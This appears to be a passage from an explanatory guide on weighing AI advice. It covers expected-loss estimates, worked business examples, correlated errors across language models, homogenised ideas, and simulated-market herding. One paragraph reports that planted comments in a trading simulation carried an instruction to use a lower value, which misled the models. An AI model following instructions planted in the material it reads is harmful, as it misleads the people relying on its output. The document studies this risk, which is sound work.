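| No | Yes | No | Use it to prepare questions for a specialist, who decides |

No study has tested this table, and its rows are a judgement about what the experiments imply. A good check comes first because it works even for a user who couldn't have judged the advice herself. But it has to test what matters, and checking a contract's spelling doesn't show whether the contract is good.

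The fourth question is the hardest to answer honestly, because a person who can't tell when advice fits poorly is also likely to be unaware that she can't. Her track record is a better guide than her confidence. She can answer yes if she has handled several such cases, learned how they turned out, and can name a fact that would reverse the usual advice. Otherwise the safer answer is no.

The figures below, all invented, apply the estimate to three common tasks, with a variant of the first:

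| Task | Advice is wrong | Nobody notices in time | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment clause | 2% | 50% | £10,000 | £100 |
| The same clause with an odd exception | 30% | 50% | £10,000 | £1,500 |
| Debugging in a test copy | 20% | 5% | £2,000 | £20 |
| Entering a foreign market | 40% | 75% | £400,000 | £120,000 |

#### A routine contract clause

A design agency's office manager asks a model whether to accept a contract under which the client pays within 30 days of an invoice. She has dealt with dozens of these clauses, so she can treat the answer as a draft and check it against the clause before she signs. A solicitor who charged £400 and caught 80 per cent of mistakes would save the agency only £80 on average.

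If the 30 days begin only when the client's own customer has paid, the same solicitor would save £1,200 on average. The two contracts may look almost identical, and a manager who has only seen the ordinary version could miss the difference. She could ask a solicitor once for a list of the exceptions that matter in her kind of contract, then look for them herself each time. Any contract that contains one of them, or a term she can't explain in her own words, belongs in the bottom row.

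#### A debugging task

A program that produces a monthly sales report crashes when an order has no date. The model's suggested fix is ten times as likely to be wrong as its advice on the routine clause, but the developer can run the fix on a copy and check the result without knowing beforehand whether the bug is unusual. The expected loss is therefore only a fifth as large as for the clause.

The developer needs to check more than whether the crash is gone, because a fix that skips every order without a date would stop the crash but leave those sales out of the total. Before asking for a fix, she should write a test with a few undated orders and the total she expects. If the program sends payments or deletes records and she has no copy to test on, a mistake would do harm immediately, so the task belongs in one of the lower rows, however good the model is at programming.

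#### Entering a new market

The chair maker from the earlier example is considering whether to sell in Norway, where it has no customers. The decision belongs in the bottom row because the case is unusual for the firm, a failure would cost £400,000, and the firm would see results only after spending most of the money. The sales director knows chairs but not Norwegian buyers, so she probably wouldn't notice if the advice suited Sweden better.

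The model can still help a good deal by listing what would have to be true for the plan to succeed, such as a minimum price per chair and access to public tenders. The director can check some of these points against official rules and ask a distributor or someone who has sold furniture there about the rest. She can also test the recommendation by changing a decisive fact, as she did with the premium range.

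The director can also move the decision to a safer row by starting smaller. If the firm first ships £20,000 worth of chairs through one distributor, a mistake costs a twentieth as much, and she sees the results before making the larger investment. She should write down beforehand what sales after six months would justify going on. A small trial can still mislead, because chairs that sell badly through one distributor may sell well through another, so it is worth asking the distributor why buyers turned the chairs down.

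## When many people receive the same advice

The sales director can test a recommendation on her own firm, but the result also depends on how many other chair makers receive the same advice. Advice can be right for each firm individually and still turn out badly when they all follow it.

Advice can lose value when many people follow it and end up competing for the same profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten firms make low-cost chairs and each earns £300,000 a year. Premium chairs could bring in £2 million of profit in total, shared equally among the firms that make them. If one firm switches, it earns £2 million. If six switch, each earns about £333,000, which is still more than before. But if all ten ask a chatbot and follow its advice to go premium, each earns only £200,000, even though the advice was right for any one firm acting alone. Some advice doesn't lose value this way,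 such as a fix for a software bug, which works just as well when a thousand developers use it.

Shared mistakes are a separate problem. Suppose ten firms each have an adviser who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the advisers err independently, the chance that all ten are wrong at once is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all pass on the same model's answer, the chance is 10 per cent.

| | Independent advisers | Identical advisers |
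|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 1 | 1 |
| At least one wrong | 65% | 10% |
| More than half wrong | about 0.015% | 10% |
| All ten wrong | 0.00000001% | 10% |

Each firm has a 10 per cent risk of failure whether the ten firms use identical advisers or independent ones. The choice matters to a bank that lends to all ten, because it can probably absorb one failure but not ten together. Identical advisers are safer only where a single failure would be a disaster, because they leave a 90 per cent chance that no firm fails.

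### How often models make the same mistake

Different models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which may make better models more likely to choose them.

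Taking the majority answer from several models works less well when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

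Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. (This is a different quantity from the effective number of answers.) Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of extra models would raise it above 2.6. Unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence, but people scored 5.8 votes on the same measure.

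Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. A few such failures may be due to faults in the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which four models from two companies all chose D, while the answer key gave B.

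These studies used questions with an answer key, which advice seldom has. Forecasting is somewhat closer to advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions. The events themselves also create some of the correlation, since two forecasters who both give an event a low probability are both far off if it happens.

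### A simulated market

Shared behaviour can help or harm, depending on whether it is right. Simulated financial markets are convenient for testing this because researchers can set an asset's true value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more alike between models that ranked higher on general benchmarks. Being made by the same company had no significant effect on how alike two models' remainders were.

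A remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may reflect a sensible response to a trend or a shortage of cash. But if traders share it, it doesn't cancel out when there are many of them:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder, ρ is the average correlation between traders, and N is the number of traders. The first term shrinks as N grows, while the second stays the same. In the experiment, the second term was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so adding more models could remove only about half of the variance.

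The link with capability is less certain than this formula makes it sound. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower their correlations even if they traded on the same ideas.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds, in which the true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, but it traded the most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly.

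In another experiment, every trader read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The gap now grew as language models replaced random traders, and reached five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders. Every order from the models had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments this fell to 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's.

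The same tendency to act alike therefore reduced risk when the models' information was good and increased it when the information was bad. But the evidence that better models make this worse is indirect. The researchers fed all traders the same false comments, which could also have misled copies of a weak model together, and they didn't compare a market of similar models with one of different models. The comments also included an instruction to use a lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow planted instructions.

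*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that measured herding in live trading. It describes experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from the prompt.

### Whether AI help makes people's ideas more alike

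People can adapt or ignore what a model tells them, so similar replies need not lead to similar decisions. Most research on this concerns creative work. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), people wrote eight-sentence stories, either alone or with up to five story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

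Later reviews also find that generative AI reduces variety, but their estimates of the loss differ. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) put it at 0.86 standard deviations, based on only six comparisons in four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small effect. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports that effect as 0.334. The larger review is more reliable, so the early studies probably overstated the loss.

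The effect also depends on how many people use the model. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express the variety in a population as

variety = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

where x is the share of people who use AI, H is the average difference between two unaided texts, A is the difference between two AI-assisted texts, and M is the difference between one of each. Suppose H is 0.60, A is 0.40 and M is 0.65. When 20 per cent of people use AI, variety rises slightly to 0.61, because their texts differ from everybody else's. When everyone does, it falls to 0.40. The first firm to take a chatbot's advice may thus do something unusual in its industry, while the fiftieth does what the others are doing.

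In the researchers' own tests, variety generally fell as people used the model more, and it fell most when they copied the model's text. Texts were more varied when people wrote the draft themselves or edited the model's, but still less varied than those by people working alone. Better design can restore some of the lost variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the Doshi and Hauser experiment with story ideas from ten different AI personas, and the resulting stories were as varied as those by unaided writers. In one of the two experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people with AI help wrote more varied texts when they had an incentive to be original.

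#### An experiment with advice

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) did not find that people's advice became more alike. For the experiment, the researchers asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For one dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the same models' output.

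People's advice picked up words and ideas from their own conversation. It shared 5 to 7 percentage points more vocabulary with that conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Yet the advice of people who had used the same chatbot did not become detectably more alike, compared with the advice of the group that read the fixed text. The chatbots' replies were very similar from one person to the next, so the variety in people's advice came from what they asked and what they chose to use.

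This counterexample is useful but limited. The comparison group had all read the same AI text, which could have made their advice more alike too and hidden an effect of the chatbots. The researchers also told the chatbots not to recommend anything and disabled pasting. With about 17 people per chatbot and dilemma, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and Rahman and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that there was none. They measured how similar the texts were but didn't count how many people recommended taking the job.

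Such a count would have been informative because the conversations did shift people's priorities in a common direction. Compared with the fixed text, all three chatbots increased the weight people gave to personal goals over obligations to others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The shift had mostly disappeared by the next task. People can therefore write quite different advice even when their priorities shift in the same direction while they are deciding.

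### Competitors who use the same model

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for student products with people's. The model's ideas were seven times as likely to be among the top 10 per cent, as judged by whether customers would buy them, but they were less varied. Newer models produced more varied ideas, and pooling ideas from several companies' models increased the variety further. A firm needs only one excellent product idea, so the narrower range may do it little harm until its rivals get the same idea from a model.

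Kim and colleagues simulated firms competing for staff, using language models to rank real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used a random mix of models, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. If every firm had used the same model, 75 per cent would have got none, because all the firms would have chosen the same quarter.

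In a version where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. The firms did worst in that case because they were less likely to hire the best people. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models agreed more than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

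A chair maker therefore shouldn't pick a weak model just to be different. She can use the default answer as a rough forecast of the advice her rivals are getting. If the short question, without any details about her firm, produces "go premium", she can work out whether the plan would still be profitable with five more premium firms in the market. This matters when firms compete for the same customers, suppliers or staff, but hardly at all for a payment clause. She is also more likely to get a plan her rivals won't copy if she includes facts they don't have, such as what a Norwegian distributor told her.

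### A second model as an independent opinion

A firm may ask a second model to check the first, and relax when the two agree. The risk is that both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10 per cent of false claims. The table compares four possible checkers:

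| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| From the same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| From another family | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| From the same family, but more accurate | 3% | 0.36 | 2.1% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations of 0.36 within families of open-weight models and 0.26 between families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. In this example, switching to another family helps about as much as choosing a more accurate checker from the same one. In their data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly with the switch, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second method, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

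A different model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. A cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

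*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes disagreement between models as strong evidence that something is worth checking. A firm can therefore use a second model as a cheap way to decide which answers a person should check first, but it shouldn't skip the check on an expensive decision just because the two models agree.

In the simulated market, false information misled the traders whichever model they ran on. Similarly, if the sales director gives two models the same briefing, and it overstates what Norwegian offices pay for a chair, both may recommend going ahead. Asking a third model wouldn't solve the problem, but a price list from the distributor would expose the mistake.
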